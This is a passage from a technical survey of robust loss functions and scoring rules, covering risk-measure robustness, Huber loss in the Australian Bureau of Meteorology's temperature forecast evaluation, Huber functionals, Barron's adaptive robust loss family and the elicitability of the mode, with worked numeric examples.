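Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that Hampel's definition is unsuitable for this purpose. It counts two distributions as close when they agree on most of their probability, even if their tails are completely different. A risk measure that is robust in this sense has to be nearly insensitive to the tail, where the largest losses are. *Law-invariant risk measures* (2014) makes the same objection. Even the mean fails Hampel's test, so failing it is little indication of how unstable a risk measure is.

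Krätschmer and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with an index. For a convex risk measure, the index is 1/p, where p is the smallest power p ≥ 1 such that the risk is finite for every loss with a finite E|Y|^p. A higher index means more robustness. Föllmer and Weber give the index for several risk measures. It is 1 for expectiles and Expected Shortfall, the highest value a convex risk measure can reach, and 1/p for a shortfall risk measure with l(e) = e^p for positive e and zero otherwise. It is infinite for Value at Risk, which is not convex.

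The entropic risk measure has an index of 0, because for any p there are losses with a finite p-th moment and an infinite E[exp(aY)]. One example is the lognormal losses for which LINEX has no finite optimal forecast. A rare large loss can also change the forecast greatly when E[exp(aY)] is finite. With a = 0.5, the LINEX forecast for the five outcomes is 18.8, and adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss of 100 raises it to 58.6. The same change raises the mean by only about 0.0000001 and the 0.8-expectile by about 0.0000002.

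Delbaen and colleagues propose a weaker test of robustness for bounded losses. A convex risk measure passes if adding a small chance of a larger loss to a sure amount changes the risk by an amount that shrinks to zero as that chance does. The entropic risk measure passes. One measure that fails is the larger of two numbers, the mean loss and the worst loss minus 1. If a position would otherwise lose nothing, any chance of a loss of 100, however small, raises this measure from 0 to at least 99.

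Bellini and colleagues prove that, for α ≥ 1/2, the α-expectiles of two distributions differ by at most α/(1 − α) times the *Wasserstein distance* between them. This distance is the smallest average gap between an outcome from one distribution and an outcome from the other, over all ways of pairing the outcomes. Unlike Hampel's notion of closeness, it depends on how far the probability has moved.

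The proof rests on a rearranged form of the condition for an expectile x, in which (·)⁺ replaces negative values by zero:

x − E[Y] = ((2α − 1)/(1 − α)) · E[(Y − x)⁺].

If the distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance d, then E[Y] and E[(Y − x)⁺] each change by at most d. The expectile can therefore move by at most d(1 + (2α − 1)/(1 − α)) = dα/(1 − α).

When the last of the five outcomes changes from 22 to 102, the distance is 80/5 = 16. The bound on the change in the 0.8-expectile is 4 × 16 = 64, and the actual change is 40, from 12 to 52. At α = 0.99 the multiplier is 99, so the bound is much looser at the high levels that a cautious supervisor might prefer.

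The bound answers the objection that expectiles are unstable when the true distribution of losses changes slightly, including in its tail. It helps less with data errors, because mistyping one of n losses by an amount M produces a Wasserstein distance of M/n, which can be arbitrarily large. With 1,000 recorded losses, a $1 billion error in one entry can raise the 0.8-expectile by up to $4 million, while a quantile moves at most to a neighbouring observation.

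## 2011 to 2022: Huber loss becomes a scoring function for forecasts

Supervisors who set capital requirements name the risk measure that banks must report, but people who ask for a sales or weather forecast often don't specify what they want, and then rank the forecasts with the error measure customary in their field. Gneiting criticized this practice in a paper that circulated from 2009 and appeared in a leading statistics journal in 2011. He proposed naming in advance either the score or the functional to be forecast, such as the mean. Murphy and Daan had already assumed in 1985 that forecasters receive a "directive", such as to forecast the mean, and called an evaluation measure consistent if it suits the directive. Gneiting found that their idea had received little recognition since.

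The wrong score can distort a ranking far more than the pessimist's narrow win under absolute error suggests. In the same simulation, Gneiting also ranks the forecasters by absolute percentage error. The asset price is close to zero on many days, and dividing by such a small outcome makes the percentage error enormous even when the forecast is off by an ordinary amount. The statistician, who knows the process perfectly, has an average score of about 258,000, where 1 stands for an error of 100%. A forecaster who states 0.0000000001 every day would rank first with a score of 1.00, even though that number carries no information, because a forecast so close to zero misses by about 100% whatever the outcome.

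Meteorologists mostly used squared error. In the 2008 volumes of four leading meteorology journals, Gneiting counted 109 papers that summarised forecast performance with an average score. Of these, 98 used squared error and 19 used absolute error, including some that used both.

### The Bureau of Meteorology's two preferences

*Huber loss as a scoring function* (Taggart, Jack and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology had to judge competing temperature forecasts for a diverse group of users. Nobody had specified which functional the forecasters should report or which score they should minimise. Squared and absolute error were the obvious candidates for the score. To choose between them, the team compared short records of errors and decided which they preferred.

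They preferred five misses of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one miss of 5°C. They also preferred one miss of 22°C and one perfect forecast to misses of 21°C and 5°C. The table shows how three losses score these records, with the Huber threshold k set to 3°C, the value the Bureau uses.

| Size of the errors (°C) | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean Huber loss, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
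| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (preferred) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 22, 0 (preferred) | 242 | 11 | 30.75 |
| 21, 5 | 233 | 13 | 34.5 |

Absolute error gives the first two records the same score. Squared error ranks the last two in the wrong order, because increasing a miss from 21 to 22 adds 43 to the total, while the miss of 5 adds only 25. Huber loss ranks both pairs in the preferred order.

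Huber loss with any other threshold below 12.5°C would also satisfy the two preferences, so they rule out the classical losses but do little to determine k. More usefully, Taggart and colleagues recommend that the threshold be larger than most ordinary errors but well below the size of a faulty reading.

The Bureau started scoring temperature forecasts with Huber loss before it had established which number forecasters should report to minimise their expected loss. In the acknowledgments to the 2022 article, Taggart thanks Harry Jack for the introduction to Huber loss and Michael Foley for deciding, about four years earlier, to start using it for the Bureau's temperature forecasts.

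### The Huber functional

For the symmetric loss, the answer is the Huber mean, the forecast at which the errors balance after clipping at ±k. Taggart and colleagues explain it with a picture. Draw the distribution function F(t), the probability that the outcome is at most t, which climbs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Mark a forecast x on the horizontal axis. The Huber mean is the x for which two areas are equal:

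- the area between the curve and the line at height 1, from x to x + k
- the area under the curve, from x − k to x

These areas are the average upward and downward pulls on the forecast. An outcome above x pulls the forecast up with a strength equal to its distance from x, capped at k. The average upward pull is therefore the integral, from x to x + k, of the probability that the outcome exceeds t, which is 1 − F(t). By the same argument, the average downward pull is the integral of F(t) from x − k to x.

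For the five equally likely outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22 with k = 2, the Huber mean is 2.5, because the area above the cumulative distribution function from 2.5 to 4.5 equals the area under it from 0.5 to 2.5. The function stays at 0.6 from 2.5 to 4.5, so the area between it and 1 is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. From 0.5 to 2.5 it takes the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the area under it is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8.

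As k grows, the two areas expand to cover everything above the curve on the right and everything below it on the left, and the balance point becomes the mean. As k shrinks, the areas become slivers of equal width. Equal areas then require equal heights, 1 − F(x) = F(x), which is the condition for the median.

Taggart extends this to losses that treat the two directions differently. If L is the ordinary Huber loss, the asymmetric version is

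αL(e) when the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − α)L(e) when it is below,

with α between 0 and 1. Taggart calls the set of optimal forecasts under this loss a *Huber functional*. The condition becomes α times the upper area equals (1 − α) times the lower area. At α = 0.75, for example, the lower area must be three times the upper one. The threshold can also differ between the two sides.

With α = 0.75, the five outcomes give these forecasts:

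| Threshold k | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 9.5 |
| 12 or more | 10.57 |

As k increases from zero, the forecast moves from the 75% quantile, 5, towards the 0.75-expectile, 10.57. In general, a Huber functional tends to a quantile as k approaches zero and to the expectile at the same level as k grows. The Bureau's loss and the coherent risk measures therefore belong to the same family, although only the expectile, the limiting case without clipping, can be coherent.

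Sometimes many forecasts are optimal. If the temperature will be either 0 or 10 with equal probability and k = 2, every forecast from 2 to 8 has the same expected loss. Both outcomes are at least 2 away from any forecast in this range, so moving the forecast within it raises the loss for one outcome by as much as it lowers the loss for the other. This happens only if the distribution has an empty stretch longer than 2k with a probability of exactly α below it. Under tilted absolute error, an empty stretch of any length in that position is enough. A continuous distribution without gaps, which is a reasonable model for temperature, has only one optimal forecast.

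### A smoothed quantile loss has a different target

People who want a quantile forecast sometimes use an asymmetric Huber loss because tilted absolute error has a kink at zero, which causes problems for gradient-based algorithms. The asymmetric Huber loss replaces the kink with a small quadratic piece, but its optimal forecast is a Huber functional rather than a quantile.

For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has a 90% quantile of 2.30. With α = 0.9 and k = 1, the optimal forecast is 2.00, and the outcome exceeds it 13.5% of the time instead of 10%. With k = 0.1, the optimal forecast is 2.26 and the outcome exceeds it 10.4% of the time, which is close enough for most purposes. But k is in the same units as the outcome, so a value that is small enough for outcomes around 100 can be far too large for outcomes around 1.

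Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, wanted an algorithm that learns a sequence of decisions by maximising a quantile of the total reward. Quantiles of discrete rewards need not be unique, so the algorithm can keep moving between equally good answers without settling on one. Other researchers had replaced the quantile loss with Huber's to make it differentiable, but Hau and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. For the temperature that is either 0 or 10, the average Huber loss is still the same for every forecast between 2 and 8.

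They use a loss whose outer parts are slightly curved instead of straight. Beyond a small threshold κ, the pull of an outcome keeps growing with distance, at a rate proportional to κ. In the example where the temperature is 0 or 10 and α = 1/2, 5 becomes the only optimal forecast. The pull of an extreme outcome is no longer bounded, but with κ = 0.0001 an outcome has to be about 10,000 units away before its pull doubles. The new loss still doesn't target the quantile exactly, but in their experiments with κ at 0.0001 or less, the estimates approached the values they had computed directly from the model.

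A forecaster can also choose a Huber functional as the target. *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023), for instance, builds on Taggart's scores to forecast Huber functionals with neural networks.

### Other scores with the same optimal forecast

Huber loss is not the only consistent score for the Huber mean. Taggart proves that, under weak conditions, the consistent scores are the ones of the form

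S = φ(Y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(Y − x) when |Y − x| ≤ k,

S = φ(Y) − φ(Y − k) − kφ′(x) when Y − x > k,

S = φ(Y) − φ(Y + k) + kφ′(x) when Y − x < −k,

where φ is any convex function. (Taggart defines the error as forecast minus outcome, so the order of the terms differs from the original.) The first line is a Bregman loss, the general form of a consistent score for the mean, and it is all that remains when k is infinite. If we divide S by k and let k shrink to zero, we get |φ′(Y) − φ′(x)|, which is the general form of a consistent score for the median.

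When φ is smooth, its role is easiest to see in the slope. If we raise the forecast slightly, S changes at the rate

−φ″(x) × (the error Y − x, clipped at ±k).

The factor φ″(x) depends only on the forecast, so we can take it outside the average over outcomes. Where it is positive, the derivative of the expected score is zero exactly when the clipped errors average zero. The Huber mean is therefore the optimal forecast for every strictly convex φ, and φ″ determines how heavily the score penalizes errors at different temperatures.

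Taking φ(t) = t²/2 makes φ″ equal to 1 everywhere and gives ordinary Huber loss. Up to a constant multiple, this is the only score for the Huber mean that depends on the error alone, because its slope must then depend only on Y − x, which forces φ″ to be constant and φ to be quadratic. Squared error is likewise the only such score for the mean, up to a constant multiple.

Fissler and Ziegel (2017), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, argue that if a functional shifts along with the data, it is natural to ask for a score whose ranking of forecasts doesn't change when we add a constant to every forecast and observation, as in converting from Celsius to kelvin. For functionals whose value is a single number, they find that such a requirement often leaves only one score, up to equivalence.

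### Elementary scores and investment decisions

Treating a miss of 2°C equally at 10°C and at 35°C is convenient, but users may not see it that way. Taggart's theory therefore breaks each consistent score into *elementary scores*, one for each temperature threshold θ. For the Huber mean, the elementary score is

½ min(|Y − θ|, k) if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero otherwise.

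With θ = 20 and k = 3, a forecast of 19 scores 1.5 if the outcome is 26. A forecast of 21 scores 0, even though it is 5 degrees too low, because the forecast and the outcome are both above 20.

Taggart and colleagues interpret the elementary score in terms of money. Joe decides every Friday whether to sell ice cream at a stadium the next afternoon. Taking part costs $120. On a day with a maximum temperature of y°C, sales bring in 40y − 680 dollars, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $240 because the cart is small. Joe breaks even at 20°C, gains $40 for each degree above that and loses $40 for each degree below it, up to 3 degrees in either direction, so the most Joe can gain or lose is $120.

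The expected profit is $40 times the average of Y − 20 after clipping at ±3. That average is positive exactly when the Huber mean with k = 3 is above 20, so Joe should sell if and only if the Huber mean exceeds 20. The mean and the median can both give bad advice:

| Possible maximum temperatures | Median | Mean | Huber mean, k = 3 | Expected profit from selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19°C (60%) or 24°C (40%) | 19 | 21 | 21 | $24 |
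| 18°C (70%) or 26°C (30%) | 18 | 20.4 | 19.3 | −$20 |

If Joe relied on the median, he would stay at home on the first Saturday and miss an expected profit. If he relied on the mean, he would sell on the second Saturday at an expected loss, because the mean counts all 8 degrees between 18 and 26, while he can profit from only some of them.

The elementary score measures what an imperfect forecast costs in decisions like this. If Joe stays at home because of a forecast of 19 and the temperature reaches 26, he misses a profit of $120, which is 80 times the elementary score of 1.5. Other members of the Huber family cover variations on Joe's decision. A bigger cart would raise the cap on profits but not the cap on losses, so the two sides would need different thresholds. If Joe paid a 25% tax on profits and got no relief for losses, a degree above 20 would be worth $30 and a degree below it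 would still cost $40, so α would be 3/7.

Any consistent score for the Huber mean is a weighted total of elementary scores, with weights given by φ″. Huber loss gives every θ the same weight, so it is a sensible summary for a public service whose users have different break-even temperatures, provided that the thresholds matter about equally and that gains and losses level off at around 3 degrees. An electricity company worried about air conditioning would put more weight on high temperatures.

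### Murphy diagrams and the Sydney comparison

A *Murphy diagram* plots a forecaster's average elementary score against θ. Ehm, Gneiting and co-authors developed these diagrams in 2016 for the mean, the median and other quantiles, and Taggart extended them to Huber functionals. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every consistent score. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which consistent score is used.

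The Bureau's example covers daily maximum temperatures at Observatory Hill in Sydney from July 2018 to June 2020. It compares the official forecasts with those from an automated system called OCF and with a forecast based only on the climate. Taggart and colleagues interpret the diagram for two users. Joe, whose break-even temperature is 20°C, could use either the official or the automated forecasts. Wendy, whose break-even temperature is 33°C, should use the official ones.

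The average Huber loss is twice the area under a forecaster's curve. With k = 3, it was 1.001 for the official forecasts, about 15% lower than the 1.182 for the automated ones. Taggart reports a p-value of 0.00065, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two systems were equally good by this measure. The automated forecasts scored better under another consistent score for the same Huber mean, but the p-value was 0.333, so this is no real evidence that they are better.

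The two scores can disagree because neither system forecasts the exact Huber mean every day. A system that did would have the lowest expected score under both. Fissler and Ziegel point out that strict consistency alone justifies a comparison only when one competitor reports the true value. For a single number such as the Huber mean, strict consistency also implies, under weak conditions, that if two forecasts are both too high or both too low, the one closer to the true value has the better expected score. But if one is too high and the other too low, the ranking can depend on φ, as it did for the LINEX forecasts of 10 and 12 when the optimum was 11.

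Over many days, the ranking can also change because each forecaster is better at different temperatures. Suppose the maximum is 15°C on one day and 35°C on another. One forecaster predicts 13°C and 34°C, and a second predicts 14.5°C and 32°C. The first has the lower total Huber loss, 2.5 against 4.6. But if the score counts only thresholds below 25°C, the second day adds nothing and the second forecaster has the lower loss, 0.1 against 2.0. Something similar must have happened in Sydney, since the automated forecasts could only score better if their Murphy curve was lower somewhere. With a p-value of 0.333, though, this may be chance. A score that puts most of its weight on a narrow range of temperatures depends on the few days when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of a threshold in that range.

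An organisation that requests the Huber mean but chooses the score afterwards can therefore still influence which forecaster wins. Fissler and Ziegel conclude that the judge should fix the score before looking at the data and disclose it to the forecasters. If the judge knows the economic cost of errors, the score should reflect it. Otherwise, they regard the best choice of score as an open problem. The Bureau was using Huber loss by about 2017, before the Sydney data existed, so it is unlikely that anyone chose it to favour the official forecasts.

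### Scoring forecasts against faulty observations

Huber designed his loss for contaminated data, and contaminated observations can also distort a forecaster's score. For example, a faulty thermometer can give a good forecast a bad score. Under squared error, faulty readings can also greatly affect a comparison between forecasters, even when all of them are scored against the same readings.

Taggart and colleagues tested this with two artificial forecasting systems. System A's errors have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. System B's errors have the same spread, but its forecasts are half a degree too high on average. They checked whether two years of daily forecasts were enough to show, at the 5% significance level, that A is better. They then repeated the test after giving each observation a 3% chance of a spike that made it 5 degrees too high.

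| Score | Chance of detecting that A is better, correct observations | The same with 3% spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 92% | 22% |
| Absolute error | 90% | 75% |
| Huber loss, k = 1.5 | 92% | 70% |

Squared error performs much worse with spikes for two reasons. Spikes make the scores much more variable, which hides real differences, and they favour B, whose forecasts are too high and therefore closer to a reading that is too high. With correct observations, B's expected squared error is 0.25 higher than A's. With a spike of 5 degrees, it is 4.75 lower, so 3% spikes reduce A's average advantage to 0.10. Under Huber loss, the advantage falls only from 0.107 to 0.082, because each extra degree of error beyond the threshold adds at most k to the loss.

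If the spikes were 10 degrees instead of 5, still in 3% of observations, B would have the lower expected squared error, and collecting more data would only make the wrong conclusion more certain. Under Huber loss, the size of a spike hardly matters once it is well past the threshold. B would have the lower expected Huber loss only if more than about 12% of observations were faulty, and the lower expected absolute error only if more than about 16% were.

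On these numbers, Huber loss is much better than squared error, but the case for choosing it over absolute error is weak, because it gains two percentage points when the observations are correct and loses five when they are not. A better reason to choose it is that the Bureau prefers five small misses to one large one.

In this test, Huber loss can replace squared error because the errors are symmetric. The mean and the Huber mean are therefore equal, so a forecaster who is asked for the mean still minimizes expected Huber loss by stating it. When outcomes are skewed, Huber loss can favor a less accurate forecast of the mean. Suppose rainfall on wet days follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm, and the judge uses Huber loss with k = 10 mm to guard against faulty gauges. The Huber mean is 8.4 mm. A forecaster who states the true mean has an expected loss of 36.5, while one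 who says 7 mm, which is 30% too low, has a smaller expected loss of 36.2. If the gauges worked, squared error would rank them correctly, with expected losses of 100 and 109.

A higher threshold reduces this problem, but it also gives faulty readings more influence on the score. For temperature, the gap between the largest ordinary errors and the typical fault may be wide enough to set k between them. This is much harder for rainfall, because a genuine downpour can be as far from the forecast as a broken gauge's reading, and Huber loss limits the influence of both.

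## 2017 to 2026: Barron's family makes robustness a parameter

Huber loss caps the pull of an extreme outcome on the forecast. With a *redescending* loss, ψ rises at first and then falls back towards zero, so the forecast nearly ignores the most extreme outcomes. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) lists the classic examples, including Tukey's biweight and Andrews' sine, and cites statistics books from the 1970s and 1980s for them. Another redescending loss takes its name from a 1978 paper by John Dennis and Roy Welsch, and Stuart Geman and Donald McClure's loss comes from a 1985 paper on medical images.

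Engineers who needed a robust loss usually tried several of these losses and kept the one that worked best. In *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (2017), Jonathan Barron, a computer-vision researcher at Google, wrote many of them as special cases of one formula, so that engineers could choose between them by setting one number.

### One formula for five losses

The formula has a shape α, which can be any real number, and a scale c > 0:

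L(e) = (|α − 2|/α) · [((e/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1].

Its derivative is

ψ(e) = (e/c²) · ((e/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2 − 1).

At α = 0 and α = 2 the formula for L would divide by zero, so Barron uses its limits there, and also its limit as α goes to minus infinity. With c = 1, the best-known members are:

| α | Usual name | L(e) | ψ(1) | ψ(3) | ψ(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | squared error (halved) | e²/2 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
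| 1 | pseudo-Huber | √(e² + 1) − 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Cauchy | log(e²/2 + 1) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| −2 | Geman–McClure | 2e²/(e² + 4) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| −∞ | Welsch | 1 − exp(−e²/2) | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

For errors much smaller than c, all of these are close to (e/c)²/2, so they differ mainly in how they treat large errors. At α = 1 the pull levels off, as it does under Huber loss, but without the sharp corner in ψ. Some recent weather models use this version in training. Between 1 and 2 the pull keeps growing, but more slowly than the error. At α = 1.5 it grows like the square root of the error. Below 1 the pull eventually shrinks as the error grows. α can also exceed 2, which makes large errors count for more than they do under squared error.

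The scale c has the same units as the outcome, like Huber's threshold k. Multiplying the errors and c by the same number doesn't change the loss. The family doesn't include absolute error, but α = 1 with a very small c comes close, because the loss is then about |e|/c − 1.

Here are the optimal forecasts for the five equally likely outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22, with c = 1:

| α | Optimal forecast, last outcome 22 | Optimal forecast, last outcome 102 | Expected loss of the optimal forecast, last outcome 22 |
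|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 22 | 33.4 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.56 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.66 |
| −2 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| −∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Barron describes the family as moving smoothly from the mean at α = 2, through something like the median at α = 1, to a local mode at α = −∞. In this example, the forecasts for low α fall below the median of 2. With c = 1, even the outcome 5 is far enough away to count as an outlier, so the forecast moves towards 1, the middle of the three closely spaced outcomes.

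At α = 0, raising the last outcome from 22 to 102 *lowers* the forecast, from 1.41 to 1.35. The outcome's upward pull falls from 0.10 to 0.02 as it moves away, so the low outcomes gain ground. This can't happen under a convex loss, and it breaks the monotonicity axiom for risk measures. (Among the convex members, only squared error gives a convex risk measure, because the whole family is symmetric.)

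### Where the loss stops being convex

To find where the loss is convex, we need the sign of ψ′, its second derivative. Write u for (e/c)²/|α − 2|. Differentiating ψ with the product rule and collecting terms gives

ψ′(e) = (1/c²) · (1 + u)^(α/2 − 2) · [1 + (α − 1)u].

The first two factors are always positive, so the sign is that of the bracket, 1 + (α − 1)(e/c)²/|α − 2|. If α is 1 or more, the bracket is positive for every error and the loss is strictly convex. If α is below 1, the bracket becomes negative once

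|e| > c√(|α − 2|/(1 − α)).

Beyond this point, the slope of the loss decreases as the error grows. The point is 1.73c at α = 0.5, 1.41c at α = 0, 1.15c at α = −2, and c for Welsch loss.

Each member of the family still has only one minimum, at an error of zero, but its average over several possible outcomes can have more than one local minimum.

### Two best forecasts

Suppose the outcome is −5 or 5 with equal probability, α = 0 and c = 1. The condition E[ψ(Y − x)] = 0 becomes

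(5 − x)/((5 − x)² + 2) = (5 + x)/((5 + x)² + 2),

and cross-multiplying reduces it to x(25 − x²) = 2x. The solutions are x = 0 and x = ±√23, or about ±4.80. The forecast 0 has an expected loss of 2.60 and is a local maximum. The other two have an expected loss of 1.96 and are both optimal.

If the odds shift slightly from even, only one of the two forecasts remains optimal. With a 49% chance of 5 the optimal forecast is −4.80, and with a 51% chance it is +4.80, while the mean moves only from −0.1 to 0.1. The pseudo-Huber forecast (α = 1) also moves a lot, from −1.93 to 1.93, but it changes continuously and is always unique.

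How much the jump matters depends on what the forecast is for. It has little effect on the expected score, since a forecaster who says −4.80 when the probability of 5 is really 51% has an expected loss only 4% above the minimum. Someone who has to act on the forecast may be alarmed that two forecasters who almost agree on the odds announce values nearly 10 units apart. But a forecast of 0 is certain to be wrong, and a user who wants to be close to the outcome about half the time is better off with either peak.

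A larger scale removes the problem in this example. The midpoint is a local maximum only if both outcomes lie beyond the point where the loss becomes concave, so the single best forecast is 0 for any c above 5/√2 (about 3.54). When the outcome has a symmetric distribution with one peak, the centre is the best forecast for every α and c. *General M-estimators of location on Riemannian manifolds* (2025) describes it as well known that the estimate may not be unique with non-convex losses, even when the data are real numbers.

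Non-convexity also makes the best forecast harder to find. In the running example with α = 0, there is a second local minimum at 21.55, beside the outlier, where the expected loss is 4.22, compared with 1.66 at the best forecast. An algorithm that starts at 20 and always moves downhill will stop there. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) describes this dependence on the starting point as the trade-off for strong resistance to outliers. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least-Squares Solutions* (Jung, Hitchcox and Forbes, 2023) adds that the dependence is worse for losses that level off completely, such as Geman–McClure and Welsch.

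With Barron's family, one possible remedy is to lower α in steps. The first search uses α = 2, where the only minimum is the mean, and each later search uses a lower α and starts where the last one ended. In the running example, the forecast goes from 6 to 2.25 to 1.41 and never comes near 21.55. This technique, called graduated non-convexity, is older than Barron's loss. It often works, but Jung and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee the global minimum.

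The alternative is to keep the loss convex and accept slightly less precision. *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching* (2024) finds the best convex loss for Cauchy-distributed errors, for which the non-convex Cauchy likelihood would be the natural choice. This convex loss closely resembles Huber's and is only slightly less efficient than the Cauchy likelihood. Even very heavy tails are therefore a weak reason to give up convexity when the distribution is symmetric.

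### The mode as a limiting case

The expected Welsch loss for a forecast x and outcome Y is 1 − E[exp(−(Y − x)²/(2c²))]. The expectation is largest where many outcomes lie within about c of x. It is proportional to the outcome's density at x after smoothing with a normal curve of standard deviation c, so the forecast that minimises expected loss is the value where the smoothed density is highest. As c shrinks, the smoothing disappears and the forecast approaches the mode, the most likely value.

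For exponentially distributed waiting times with mean 1 and mode 0, the optimal Welsch forecast falls from 0.97 at c = 5 to 0.70 at c = 1, 0.18 at c = 0.1 and 0.03 at c = 0.01. *A Statistical Learning Approach to Modal Regression* (2017) establishes the same pattern for regression. The method estimates the conditional mode if the scale tends to zero, and the conditional mean if the scale grows with the sample size and the noise has mean zero.

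A small c also changes the kind of robustness a loss provides. If 5 and 22 both become one million in the running example, Welsch loss with c = 1 still gives a forecast of 1. With c = 0.5, the forecast jumps to one million, because two bad values that agree exactly outweigh three outcomes spaced 1 apart. Cauchy loss with c = 0.5 would keep the forecast near those three outcomes, because it keeps growing with distance, so being far from three outcomes adds more loss than being far from two. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* cites Huber's 1984 result that unbounded redescending losses like this one have a breakdown point of one half.

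For any fixed c, the best forecast under Welsch loss is the peak of a smoothed density, not the mode itself. If the outcome can take only separate values, such as whole numbers, a score of 0 for an exact hit and 1 for a miss makes the mode, the most likely value, the best forecast. This score is useless for continuous outcomes because every forecast misses with probability 1.

Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring function elicits the mode for all distributions with a density. His proof relied on tall, narrow spikes with almost no probability in them, which left open whether the mode is elicitable for more ordinary distributions. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) showed that it is not, even if every distribution has a continuous density with a single peak.

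Their argument uses two densities that are nearly uniform between 0 and 10, one with a slight peak at 3 and the other with a slight peak at 7. A strictly consistent score must give the forecast 3 the better expected score under the first density and the forecast 7 the better one under the second. As the peaks shrink, both densities approach the same uniform density, so the two forecasts must have equal expected scores under it. Repeating the argument over other intervals shows that the two forecasts must have the same score for almost every outcome, so the score can't distinguish between them. The mode passes the convex-level-set test, which rules out the variance and Expected Shortfall, so that test would not have revealed this problem.

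The variance can be computed from two elicitable quantities, the mean and the mean of the square. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that the mode can't be computed from any finite list of elicitable quantities that are determined by an equation of the form E[V(r, Y)] = 0, as means, quantiles and expectiles are.

They also tested a practical substitute, the midpoint of the interval of a given length that is most likely to contain the outcome. This midpoint is elicitable with a score that is 0 if the outcome falls within the interval around the forecast and 1 otherwise. They drew 10,000 observations from a mixture of two normal distributions, with a narrow peak near −2 and a broad one at 2 that is about 3% lower. For intervals extending 0.1 or less on each side, the best-scoring midpoint was nearer the lower, broad peak in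 553 to 576 of 1,000 trials. This probably happens so often because the broad peak has more places where observations can cluster by chance. So even with a consistent score, it may take an enormous number of cases for the right answer to score best.

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, get a more encouraging result by letting the interval shrink. They call a functional asymptotically elicitable if a sequence of elicitable functionals converges to it, and show that the mode qualifies when the density is continuous and has one peak. Their smooth version replaces the interval with a kernel, a weighting curve centred on the forecast. With a normal kernel, this is Welsch loss with a shrinking scale c. A judge who wants forecasts of the mode can therefore use Welsch loss with a small c, but should tell forecasters its value,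 because it determines what they should report.

### Fitting the shape to the data

Choosing α by trial and error is slow, but minimising the average loss over α does not work, because the minimum is at the lowest α allowed, whatever the data. Barron notes that for any given error the loss never falls when α rises, and Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it rises strictly unless the error is zero. In the running example, the expected loss falls from 33.4 to 0.56 as α goes from 2 to minus infinity, only because the loss function has changed. Minimising over c fails too, since a huge c makes every loss tiny.

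Barron's solution is to turn the loss into a probability density for the error:

p(e) = exp(−L(e))/(c·Z(α)),

where Z(α) is the integral of exp(−L(e)) over all errors when c = 1. Dividing by c·Z(α) makes the total probability 1. The quantity to minimise is then

−log p(e) = L(e) + log c + log Z(α).

A density that gives more probability to large errors must give less to small ones, and the term log Z(α) in the loss accounts for this. It is 0.92 at α = 2 (the normal distribution), 1.19 at α = 1 and 1.49 at α = 0 (the Cauchy distribution). Lowering α from 2 to 0 reduces the loss for errors larger than about 1.7c and increases it for smaller ones. For the five outcomes with c = 1 and the forecasts in the table, the average loss including this term is 34.3 at α = 2 and 3.15 at α = 0, so minimizing it favors heavy tails. For errors of 0, ±0.5 and ±1, the averages are 1.17 and 1.70, which favors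 the normal distribution.

This works only for α ≥ 0. When α is negative, the loss levels off. Geman–McClure loss, for example, never exceeds 2, so exp(−L) never falls below exp(−2), about 0.135. The area under such a curve is infinite, and no constant can scale it to 1.

The adaptive version is therefore a scoring rule in which a forecaster submits x, α and c and receives the logarithmic score of the density they define. This score evaluates the whole density, not just the point forecast x. If the judge fixes α and c beforehand, log c and log Z(α) are the same for every forecaster, so the ranking is the same as under L.

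Fitting α to the errors of the forecasters under test makes the ranking unreliable. Suppose forecaster A has errors of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2.5 over five days, and forecaster B has an error of 1 every day. The judge sets c = 1 and picks whichever of the shapes 0, 1 and 2 best fits all the errors together. The best fit to these ten errors is α = 2, and B wins with a total loss of 2.5 against A's 3.1. If a third forecaster enters and misses by 8 every day, the best fit becomes α = 0, and A wins with 1.4 against B's 2.0, although A's and B's forecasts haven't changed. Fitting a separate α for each forecaster would be worse, because each would be scored with their own loss function. A judge can instead fit α to older errors and fix it before the contest begins.

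### Barron's experiments

Barron tested the loss by training image models with it. The first experiment trained variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress and reconstruct images, on photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual model gives every pixel value a normal distribution. Barron replaced that distribution with the new density and fitted a separate α, between 0 and 3, and a separate c for each output during training. The table gives a lower bound on the log-probability of images not used in training, so higher is better.

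| How the model represents images | Normal | Cauchy | Student's t | Barron's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
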